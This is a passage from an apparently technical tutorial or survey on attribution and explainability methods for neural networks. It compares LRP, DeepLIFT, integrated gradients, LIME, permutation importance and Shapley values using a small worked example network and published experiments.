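The averaging can also hide positions that affect the score. Suppose a single feature map has two positions with values A(1) = 4 and A(2) = 1, and the class score is A(1) − A(2). The score is 3, but the slopes of 1 and −1 average to zero, so Grad-CAM produces a blank map. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each position's value by its own slope, which gives 4 and −1. These add up to the score.

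To get finer detail, some users multiply a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the combined map still has the faults caused by guided backpropagation discarding negative signals.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes back the output itself instead of a slope. The output is the starting amount of relevance. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its input:

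relevance of i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) · relevance of j

Here z_ij is the value of unit i times its weight into unit j. In the example network, the two hidden units contribute 5 and −1.5 to the output of 3.5, so these are their relevances. The first unit's input of 5 consists of 4 from x1 and 1 from x2, which receive relevances of 4 and 1. The second unit's input of 1.5 consists of 4 from x1, −0.5 from x2 and −2 from the bias, so its relevance of −1.5 splits into −4 for x1, 0.5 for x2 and 2 for the bias. The total relevance is 0 for x1 and 1.5 for x2, and the remaining 2 stays with the bias.

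This is the same answer as gradient times input, and Ancona and colleagues prove that the two always agree when every nonlinear function in the network is a ReLU. Sarpong and Commey say that the equality fails when the network has biases. The two statements refer to different versions of LRP. Ancona and colleagues include the bias in the sum in the denominator, as in the calculation above, while Sarpong and Commey's formula leaves it out. Without the bias, the second unit's input counts as 3.5, its relevance of −1.5 splits into −1.71 and 0.21, and the totals are 2.29 for x1 and 1.21 for x2, which add up to 3.5. The treatment of biases changes which variable comes first in this example, so anyone who reports an LRP score should say how they handled them.

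The denominator usually also includes a small constant, ε, to avoid division by numbers close to zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses an ε of 0.1 and notes that this damps the relevance passing through units with small inputs. In the example network, adding 0.1 to every denominator changes the scores from (0, 1.5) to about (0.17, 1.41).

Basic LRP can fail with nonlinear functions other than ReLU. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP in effect replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input. The two are equal for a ReLU. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 for inputs near 0, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. In their tests with sigmoid networks, LRP's scores concentrated on a few inputs and were not meaningful.

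### Positive-only rules and the last layers

Basic LRP heatmaps are as noisy as those from gradient times input, so users often prefer variants that favour positive contributions. The extreme variant, the z⁺ rule, passes relevance only along positive contributions. In the example network, the second hidden unit contributes negatively to the output, so it receives no relevance. The first unit receives all 3.5 and divides it 4 to 1, giving x1 a score of 2.8 and x2 a score of 0.7. These scores add up to the output, but the ratio between them would be the same if the second unit didn't exist.

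A more serious problem with the z⁺ rule is that, in deep networks, the heatmap has nearly the same pattern whatever the last layer passes back. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traces this to the matrices that the rule multiplies to pass relevance back through the layers. These matrices have no negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of them approaches a matrix whose columns all point in the same direction.

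For example, suppose each layer has two units. At each step, the first unit passes 80% of its relevance to the first unit below and 20% to the second, while the second unit passes 30% to the first and 70% to the second. The table shows how a total relevance of 1 is divided after each step, starting from either unit.

| Layers passed | Starting in the first unit | Starting in the second unit |
|---|---|---|
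| 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.63, 0.38 | 0.56, 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.599, 0.401 |

After ten layers, you can no longer tell from the result where the relevance started, which in a classifier is the class that the user wants explained. Sixt and colleagues compared one picture's z⁺ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in VGG-16. With both maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the difference between them was 0.000371.

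The tests used VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 images, and also a small network. The failure affected LRP with the z⁺ rule, deep Taylor decomposition (a related method that uses the same rule after ReLU layers) and several others. Some LRP variants subtract part of the negative relevance. These still converged with the usual settings, and settings strong enough to prevent convergence produced noisy maps. Basic LRP does not have this problem, since it is equivalent to gradient times input and its matrices contain negative numbers. The effect is weaker in convolutional layers than in fully connected layers, because a convolution mixes only neighbouring positions.

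*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends the modified rules by reinterpreting their maps as showing which information from the input the network uses, not as assigning scores to inputs. One can then compare the maps for successive layers to find where an error arises. In one of the paper's examples, colour and background fade from layer to layer while a drain and a human figure become dominant. The maps may be useful for this, but the reinterpretation concedes the main point to Sixt and colleagues, since a map that doesn't score the inputs can't show how much each one contributed to the output.

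A repair from 2026 keeps the non-negative weights and stores the negative evidence separately. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks, g − h, that have no negative weights. They use the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. For the example network this gives

g = ReLU(2·x1 + x2) + 0.5·x2 + 2

h = max(2·x1, 0.5·x2 + 2)

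At (2, 1), g is 7.5 and h is 4, and the difference is 3.5 as before. The slopes of g are (2, 1.5) and those of h are (2, 0). The ordinary gradient gives only the zero slope for x1, while the split shows that it comes from two slopes of 2 cancelling.

In deep networks the values in g and h become very large because nothing cancels. Zimmermann and Loho therefore shift the activations and subtract part of the slopes. Their setting for this runs from 0 (the pure split) to 0.5 (a multiple of the ordinary gradient). In their main results for VGG-16, the gradient-based versions use 0.4, which is closer to the ordinary gradient than to the pure split.

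SplitCAM's results are mixed. Its best version at locating objects placed its highest score on the object in 93.8% of images, against 88.7% for guided backpropagation, the best of the older methods. On a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first, that version scored only 0.165, below the 0.203 for random scores. LayerCAM, an older method related to Grad-CAM, did best on this test with 0.317, against 0.300 for the best SplitCAM version. Guided backpropagation's good result at locating objects is also a reason for caution about the location test, because a method that partly redraws the image could do well on it without explaining the classification.

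### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT addresses saturation by comparing two runs of the network, one on the input and one on a baseline. For each unit it records how much the unit's input and output differ between the two runs. Its Rescale rule then replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with a ratio:

multiplier = (output − output at baseline) / (input − input at baseline)

The multipliers propagate backward through the network in the same way as gradients, and each input's final score is its multiplier times the difference between its value and the baseline.

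With baseline (0, 0), the first hidden unit of the example network goes from 0 to 5 in both its input and its output, so its multiplier is 1. The second unit's input goes from −2 to 1.5, a change of 3.5, while its output goes from 0 to 1.5. Its multiplier is 1.5/3.5 = 3/7. The scores are

x1: 2 · (2·1 − 2·3/7) = 16/7 ≈ 2.29

x2: 1 · (1·1 + 0.5·3/7) = 8.5/7 ≈ 1.21

They add up to 3.5. The bias receives nothing because it is the same in both runs and cancels in the difference. DeepLIFT also removes the jump at the threshold of ReLU(x − 10). With a baseline of 0, its score for x just above 10 equals the output, which is small. Ancona and colleagues prove that basic LRP and DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros are the same method in a network without biases, provided that the nonlinear functions output 0 for an input of 0.

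DeepLIFT was the only modified backward rule that passed Sixt and colleagues' tests. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged to a fixed pattern, as the z⁺ rule does.

A second rule, RevealCancel, deals with positive and negative contributions that cancel inside a unit. It averages the effect of the positive part measured before and after adding the negative part, and does the same for the negative part with the roles reversed. For the second unit of the example network, this gives 1.75 for the positive part and −0.25 for the negative part, and the final scores are 2.25 for x1 and 1.25 for x2. Averaging over the two orders of switching the variables on gives the same scores.

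The Rescale and RevealCancel rules can give very different attributions. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of zeros, Rescale attributes the whole output to the smaller input, while RevealCancel attributes half to each. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the Rescale result misleading, because both inputs have to be large for the output to be large.

They tested this on simulated 200-letter DNA sequences into which they had inserted short patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, recognise. One of the network's tasks was to detect sequences containing both patterns. Gradient times input, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and integrated gradients occasionally missed TAL1 in these sequences. Using RevealCancel in the last hidden layer fixed this. Guided backpropagation wrongly gave TAL1 positive scores for the task of detecting GATA1. The simulation has a known answer, which is a strength,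 but detecting both patterns is much like taking a minimum, the case for which they designed RevealCancel.

DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, as does LRP without biases in the denominator. The two networks given earlier that agree on every input, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)), both output 1 at (3, 1). With a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. This contradicts Sarpong and Commey, who list the Rescale rule as implementation invariant.

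Multiplication inside the network also causes problems, as in the gates of LSTMs, a type of network for text and other sequences. Ancona and colleagues use the function ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2), which outputs 4 at (3, 2). If DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient for the product, it gives each variable a score of 4, so the scores add up to 8, twice the output.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also compares the input with a baseline, but it uses only true gradients. The method moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line and adds up the slopes on the way. Let α run from 0 to 1 along this line. As α increases, each variable changes at the rate x_i − x′_i, so the output changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)·∂f/∂x_i. Adding up these changes over the whole line gives the total change in the output, f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of each variable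 as its own part of this total:

score of input i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i, taken at x′ + α·(x − x′), dα

Completeness follows directly. It needs the function to be smooth almost everywhere, and the corners of a ReLU do no harm.

In the example network, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α). The first hidden unit is active along the whole line. The second receives 3.5α − 2, so it switches on at α = 4/7. The slopes are (2, 1) before that point and (0, 1.5) after it.

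x1: 2 · (4/7·2 + 3/7·0) = 16/7 ≈ 2.29

x2: 1 · (4/7·1 + 3/7·1.5) = 8.5/7 ≈ 1.21

The result here matches DeepLIFT's Rescale rule exactly, as it would for any network with one hidden layer. As α increases, the input to each hidden unit changes at a constant rate, so the unit's average slope equals DeepLIFT's ratio. In a deeper network, the inputs to later units don't change at a constant rate, so the two methods can differ. Ancona and colleagues found that the methods usually gave similar results on image and text classifiers, except in an LSTM.

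Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both of the networks that DeepLIFT scores differently, because gradients depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it. The method also satisfies linearity, meaning the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores.

These properties don't determine the path. Changing the variables one at a time also gives complete scores, but the scores depend on the order. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives two variables equal scores when swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline. Averages over several paths, such as Shapley values relative to a baseline, can also meet this requirement, so the straight line is a reasonable choice but not the only one. Economists had already used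 the straight-line formula to divide the cost of a project among its participants.

Software approximates the integral by an average over m points on the line. With one point, at the input, the result is gradient times input. In the example network, the scores approach their true values as follows:

| Steps | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 1.225 | 3.425 |
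| 100 | 2.28 | 1.215 | 3.495 |

Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. By completeness, the scores should add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. If they don't, the user should increase the number of steps. Passing this check shows that the sum is accurate, but not that the baseline was a good choice.

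The scores can expose faults in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a particular protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours, because the network's design prevented it from using the neighbours properly. In a question classifier, the word "charles" counted as evidence that a question called for a yes or no answer.

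The next table compares the methods on the example network at (2, 1). Its last row uses a second baseline, (1, 0).

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| LRP, bias in the denominator | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| LRP, bias left out | 2.29 | 1.21 | 3.5 |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | 2.8 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale, from (0, 0) | 2.29 | 1.21 | 3.5 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel, from (0, 0) | 2.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
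| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 2.29 | 1.21 | 3.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

### Choosing a baseline

The last row reverses the ranking of the variables. On the line from (1, 0) to (2, 1), the second hidden unit is active from the start, so the slope of x1 is zero throughout. The output at (1, 0) is already 2, and x2 accounts for the remaining 1.5. So x1 contributed most of the output if its normal value is 0, but if its normal value is 1, its rise to 2 contributed nothing.

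Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users choose a baseline by asking what they want to measure differences against. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline, because it contains no object and the classifier's score for it is usually close to zero. The attribution scores then account for nearly all of the output. But each attribution score contains the factor x_i − x′_i, so a black pixel always scores zero, even if the classifier recognises an animal by its black fur.

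Sundararajan and colleagues require the baseline to contain no signal as well as produce a low output. A low output alone would allow, for example, a picture of a microscope changed imperceptibly so that a network gives it a score of zero for "elephant". Used as the baseline for an elephant picture, it would leave traces of the microscope in the heatmap. Black images and random noise both meet the no-signal requirement, although black may give cleaner edges.

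A blurred copy of the image, used as the baseline, keeps the rough colours but removes the detail, so it suits questions about texture and shape. It also avoids penalising dark pixels. However, any colour that blurring leaves unchanged receives no attribution, because it is the same in the image and the baseline.

With the dataset average as the baseline, each score is relative to a typical case, which is often what users of medical or credit models want. The average usually lies near real data for tables of measurements, but it can be very unusual for images, since the average of a large photo collection is close to uniform grey.

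The expected gradients method avoids choosing a single baseline by drawing baselines from the training data and averaging the integrated gradients over them. If (0, 0) and (1, 0) were equally common in the example, the scores would be about 1.14 for x1 and 1.36 for x2. They add up to 2.5, the difference between 3.5 and the average baseline output of 1. The averaged scores have a clear meaning when the comparison is with a population, but they hide that x1 matters a great deal relative to one baseline and not at all relative to the other.

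Other kinds of data need different baselines. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results with both the background frequencies of the four letters and shuffled copies of each sequence. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replaced each word's vector with zeros. No real word has this vector, but training tends to give unimportant words vectors with small values, so all zeros can represent a word with no importance.

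The straight path from the baseline can also cause problems, because it may pass through inputs unlike any in the training data. Sarpong and Commey describe two alternatives for images. Blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Guided integrated gradients chooses its path based on the gradients along the way, to reduce noise. It remains complete but no longer guarantees that interchangeable variables get equal scores.

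### When the zero point moves

What a baseline of zeros means depends on how someone coded the data, as with the Charles River variable in the house-price example. Suppose that we record x1 as its distance above 1. The input (2, 1) becomes (1, 1), and adjusting the biases gives a network with the same weights and the same predictions:

ReLU(2·x1 + x2 + 2) − ReLU(2·x1 − 0.5·x2)

The point (0, 0) in the new coding corresponds to (1, 0) in the old one. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros now gives attributions of (0, 1.5) instead of (2.29, 1.21).

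Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this on handwritten digits in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on images with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same images shifted to values from −1 to 0 by changing only the first layer's biases. Both networks were 98.3% accurate and gave identical predictions. Their heatmaps were also identical for the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, but differed for gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. SmoothGrad's heatmaps differed whenever those of the method it was averaging did.

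Integrated gradients with a black baseline passed this test, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which shifted along with the images. It failed when they added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a constant. The pattern appeared in the heatmaps, although it did not affect the adjusted network's output. They also made a shift from a hand-drawn cat to show that someone could choose a misleading heatmap in advance. Among the methods that divide the output into contributions, only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from how the inputs vary together in the data, gave the same heatmaps after both the constant and checkered shifts. It was among the methods that later failed Sixt and colleagues' tests.

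Kindermans and colleagues conclude that an attribution should not change when a transformation of the data leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Integrated gradients can meet this requirement for any constant shift, including the checkered one, if the baseline is shifted along with the data, because the difference x − x′ and all the slopes along the line then stay the same. A uniformly black baseline failed because it was not the old baseline with the pattern added. Defining a baseline by what it represents, such as a blank page or an average patient, and transforming it along with the data avoids this failure. Gradient times input cannot be fixed this way, because its reference is always zero.

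## Removing, shuffling and resampling inputs

Some attribution methods change the inputs, run the network again and compare the outputs. They don't need weights or gradients, so they work on any model that a user can query. But they need a replacement for any input they remove, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one input with a baseline value and records how far the output falls. In the example network at (2, 1), replacing x1 with 0 lowers the output from 3.5 to 1, so x1 scores 2.5. Replacing x2 with 0 lowers it to 2, so x2 scores 1.5. The scores add up to 4, although replacing both inputs lowers the output by only 3.5.

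The extra 0.5 comes from an interaction. Starting from (0, 0), x1 alone raises the output by 2 and x2 alone raises it by 1, but together they raise it by 3.5, because x2 also reduces the second hidden unit's input by 0.5, which matters only when x1 is large enough to switch that unit on. Removing either variable loses the 0.5, so occlusion counts it twice. An interaction can also make the sum too small, as in the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), where both inputs score 0 at (1, 1).

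For images, users usually cover a patch instead of a single pixel. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes moving a grey square across a picture while recording the classifier's output, to test whether the network recognises the object or relies on its surroundings. The patch size can change the heatmap radically, so *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) compares maps made with patches from 5 × 5 to 53 × 53 pixels.

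### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes several parts of the input at once and fits a linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For text and images it works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in an image they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
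2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed. In an image, LIME greys them out.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a setting called the kernel width.
5. Fit a weighted linear model that predicts the network's output from which parts are present. Its coefficients are the scores. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of parts with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero.

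In the example network, each variable is either present or replaced with 0, so there are four possible copies, with outputs 3.5, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that LIME draws them equally often, that D² is the number of removed variables, and that the linear model has a constant term and keeps both variables. The scores are then

x1: 2 + 0.5·p

x2: 1 + 0.5·p

where p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²))

With a very wide kernel, p is close to 1/2 and the scores are 2.25 and 1.25. With a very narrow one, p is close to 1 and the scores are 2.5 and 1.5, the same as for occlusion. The kernel width therefore determines how much of the interaction counts toward each variable's score.

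For tabular data, LIME by default adds random noise to the variables instead of removing them. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) prove in *GLIME* that fitting a plain linear model to the network's outputs after adding normally distributed noise to the input gives the SmoothGrad scores. For the example network, these were 0.15 for x1 and 1.46 for x2 at a standard deviation of 0.5. So x1 is the leading variable when LIME removes variables but almost irrelevant when it adds this noise.

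LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned an accident of the dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that LIME can't handle. Selecting superpixels can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", and a linear model won't fit a network that is highly nonlinear even close to the input.

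### How LIME's settings change the answer

A narrow kernel suits a network whose output changes quickly around the input, but users seldom know how quickly it changes. *Green LIME* (2025) calls it difficult, if not impossible, to specify a reasonable width in that situation. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, showed the difficulty with artificial data. A decision tree split the data into six regions, and in each region three of the eight variables determined the class. With its default noise, LIME mostly picked out the variables that defined the regions. When the researchers cut the noise to a tenth for a point in one region, LIME found the three variables that mattered there. Both explanations describe the model, but over neighbourhoods of different sizes.

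Narrow kernels have a problem of their own, because almost every copy gets a negligible weight. The default width for images is 0.25. With 20 superpixels, Tan and colleagues calculate, a copy that lacks just one superpixel has a weight of about one ten-millionth, and only about one copy in 50,000 lacks one or none. The fit also includes a penalty on large coefficients, which then outweighs the data, so the scores are close to zero and their order depends on chance. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the 20 top-scoring superpixels from runs with different random seeds had an average overlap of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies. (The overlap, or Jaccard index, is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number in either.)

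Tan and colleagues propose drawing the copies in proportion to their weights, and report stable explanations from 200 to 400 copies. At the default width, this stability may not mean that the explanations are informative. Their formula keeps each superpixel with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−16)), so for a picture with 20 superpixels, the chance that any of 400 copies differs from the original is about one in a thousand. Runs that use only unaltered copies will agree, but they can't show which superpixels matter.

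The number of copies matters most when there are many inputs. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a recurrent network to predict sepsis from 25 measurements in each of 24 hours, or 600 inputs. They ran LIME 20 times on each of two patients, with 1,000 copies per run. Two runs had the same top input only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for the other. The average overlap between the top five inputs was 0.26 and 0.18, where 0.25 means that two runs share two of their five inputs.

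Each time LIME selects a variable, their remedy checks whether that variable would probably still rank first in a fresh sample. If not, it generates more copies, up to 100,000. The overlap between the top-five lists rose to 1.0 for the first patient and 0.78 for the second. More copies reduce random variation, but they can't make a linear model suitable for the network. Zhou and colleagues doubt that a linear model with a few inputs is suitable here.

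The results aren't always unstable. In 100 runs on one newsgroup post, Zhang and colleagues got the same three informative words every time. Repeating a run with different seeds is a way to check a particular case. This is worthwhile for images, because *SAM* (2020) found that the heatmaps often changed with the seed and the number of copies.

Segmentation, the division of an input into parts, determines what counts as one feature. At (1, 1), LIME with a narrow kernel gives the two inputs of 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) scores near 0 if they are separate parts, but a joint score of 1 if they are merged. The same can happen in a photograph when either of two wheels is enough for the network to recognise a bicycle. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) sorts the variants that researchers have designed to deal with LIME's problems.

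### Shuffling a variable across the data

Permutation importance is a global score. Breiman proposed it in 2001 for random forests, which average many decision trees, but it works for any model:

1. Measure the trained model's average error on a dataset.
2. Shuffle the values of one variable across the cases, and leave the other variables and the target as they are.
3. Measure the error of the same model on the shuffled data, without retraining.
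4. Subtract the first error from the second. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

Suppose a dataset contains only the points (0, 0) and (2, 1), and the targets are the example network's own outputs, 0 and 3.5, so the error starts at zero. Swapping the two values of x1 produces the points (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose outputs are 2 and 1. The squared errors are 4 and 6.25, which average 5.125. Swapping the values of x2 instead gives an average of 1.625, so x1 is the more important variable.

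Ecologists brought the same idea to neural networks. Kemp and colleagues called their version holdback input randomisation and tested it on simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships. It ranked the variables correctly on every dataset and did at least as well as the connection weights method. It makes no assumptions about the network's architecture and, unlike Olden and Jackson's test, requires no retraining.

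The profile method of Lek and colleagues shows the direction and shape of an effect, which a single number can't. It plots the predictions across one variable's whole range, once for each of several fixed levels of the other variables, such as their minimum, 20th percentile and maximum, as the guide to NeuralNetTools describes. In the example network, raising x1 from 0 to 3 lifts the output from 0 to 2 when x2 is 0, from 1 to 3.5 when x2 is 1, and from 3 to 6.5 when x2 is 3. Each curve rises and then levels off, and the rise is larger when x2 is larger, which shows that x1 and x2 interact.

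### Inputs that never occur

Both the profile method and shuffling can produce combinations of input values that are absent from the data. The two-point dataset above contains neither (2, 0) nor (0, 1), yet the importance scores depend entirely on the network's outputs at those points. These inputs are off-distribution, and training did not constrain the network's behaviour on them.

Suppose x1 and x2 are always identical, each with a variance of 1, and the target equals both. The three functions in the table all predict the target perfectly on such data, but their permutation importances, measured in squared error, are very different.

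| Function | Shuffling x1 | Shuffling x2 | Shuffling both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 11·x1 − 10·x2 | 242 | 200 | 2 |

Shuffling replaces a value with an unrelated one, and the squared difference between two unrelated values averages twice the variance, or 2. The score is therefore 2 times the square of the variable's coefficient, which gives 2·11² = 242 for x1 in the last row. The data can't determine the coefficients, because any pair that adds up to 1 predicts perfectly. Applying the same shuffle to both variables keeps them identical, so all three functions score 2. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) addresses this kind of ambiguity by finding the largest and smallest reliance on a variable among all models that predict well.

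Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, showed that the problem also arises with trained models. (They later published the work with Zhou as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*.) They simulated a target from ten variables:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

All the variables were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They were independent, except in one version where x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear models on 2,000 cases, and repeated the simulation many times. With independent variables, permutation importance ranked the variables correctly for all three kinds of model. With the correlation, it ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5 for the forests and networks, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above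 x9, which has a larger one. The ranking for the linear models was still correct.

They attribute the error to extrapolation. Shuffling x1 produces cases with a high x1 and a low x2, which are almost absent from the training data. In a further test, x1 and x2 were correlated but only x1 affected the target. They trained 100 networks and found that predictions varied much more between networks in these nearly empty regions. This variation increases the error after shuffling, which inflates the importance of both variables.

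*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats the ten-variable simulation and only partly reproduces the earlier result. The forests again overrated x1 and x2, but the networks' scores stayed close to those for independent variables. Shuffling correlated inputs therefore doesn't always give misleading scores. The outcome depends on how the particular network extrapolates, which can't be determined from its accuracy on ordinary data.

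Shuffling can also mislead when the model is linear. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression that included products of variables to the Boston house prices. Shuffling the variable for land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is 84. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the error rose by 0.72.

### Remedies and their costs

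Hooker and Mentch recommend two main alternatives. One is conditional shuffling, which draws the replacement for x1 from values that are plausible given the other variables. The other is to drop x1, train a new model and measure how much accuracy is lost. In their simulation, these methods and combinations of them ranked the variables in the same order, and all gave x1 and x2 lower scores when the two were correlated.

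The lower scores measure what a variable adds once the others are known. In the example with identical inputs, conditional shuffling can't change anything, because the only plausible value of x1 is the value of x2. Both variables score 0 in all three functions, and dropping either one and retraining also gives 0. In the ten-variable simulation, the correct conditional importance of x1 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises to 0.9, which is below that of x7, whose coefficient is half as large. Hooker and Mentch's most reliable check is to remove or shuffle pairs of variables together and retrain.

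Conditional shuffling requires a second model of how each variable depends on the others, and the result depends on that model. Borgonovo and colleagues obtained 0.72 for the zoning variable by transforming every variable to a normal distribution, predicting the zoning variable from the others, and shuffling only the prediction errors. Another restricted method, which generates artificial copies of the variables known as knockoffs, gave 54.

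Dropping variables requires training a new network for each one. *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables* (2019) calls this time-consuming even for a network with 16 inputs and 181 weights, because each new network needs its own tuning. For large networks, *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) replaces the retraining with a linear approximation around the trained weights. Even exact retraining shows how well other networks can predict without the variable, which may differ from how the original network uses it.

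Unrestricted shuffling also has a good defence, because a model's response to unusual inputs is part of its behaviour. If x1 and x2 are readings from two sensors and one of them fails, 11·x1 − 10·x2 will produce extreme outputs, and an importance of 242 reflects that risk. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the average squared change in the output under unrestricted shuffling is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the variable. Conditional shuffling doesn't guarantee this, as the three functions show. An auditor therefore has a reason to use unrestricted shuffling when checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic at all, but not when finding out which variables the model's accuracy on ordinary cases depends on. Shapley methods involve the same choice, between marginal and conditional value functions.

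### Realistic replacements

Generative models, which produce new data resembling their training data, can supply plausible replacement values. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) uses one made of decision trees for tabular data. After a single fit, the model can draw any number of values for a variable given some or all of the others, so users can choose which variables to hold fixed. They must also choose how finely the trees divide the data. If the divisions are very fine, the replacements hardly differ from the original values and the test can miss important variables. If they are coarse, the replacements ignore some of the correlations between variables and the test can flag irrelevant variables as important.

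Inpainting fills a removed image region with content that fits its surroundings. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* applied it to occlusion and LIME in 2019 and found the heatmaps less sensitive to the settings. According to *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), medical researchers have used inpainting to replace lesions with healthy-looking tissue.

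Current image generators still limit what users can remove from an image. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses one, Stable Diffusion, to replace pixels when testing explanations. It replaces whole patches because the generator fills in scattered single pixels poorly. It never replaces more than half of an image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. It also leaves out classes that the generator can't draw properly.

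The replacement can also restore what the user wanted to remove. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which combines LIME with inpainting, a superpixel covered three rose hips but left traces of them at its edge, and the inpainting model used the traces to draw the rose hips again. When the removed area was widened by a few pixels, the model filled it with background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped significantly. But the widened area includes pixels from neighbouring superpixels, which may account for part of the drop. Widening doesn't help when the rest of the picture makes the object predictable. If the inpainting model redraws a bicycle's missing wheel, the wheel gets a score near zero, as identical inputs do under conditional shuffling.

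## Shapley values for a network's inputs

In the example network, occlusion counts the interaction between x1 and x2 twice, while the Shapley value counts it once. A variable's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output when the variables are switched on one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In a model, the variables are the players and the output is the proceeds.

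### Averaging over every order

With baseline (0, 0), the example network outputs 0 when both variables are off, 2 with x1 alone, 1 with x2 alone and 3.5 with both. There are only two orders:

| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| x2, then x1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Average | 2.25 | 1.25 |

With baseline (1, 0), the four outputs are 2, 2, 3 and 3.5. x1 adds 0 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, while x2 adds 1 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, so the Shapley values are (0.25, 1.25). Integrated gradients gave (0, 1.5) from the same baseline. Its straight path does not pass through the point (1, 1), where the second hidden unit is off and a larger x1 still raises the output.

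The general formula needs a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the variables in the set S are known. For n variables,

Shapley value of i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

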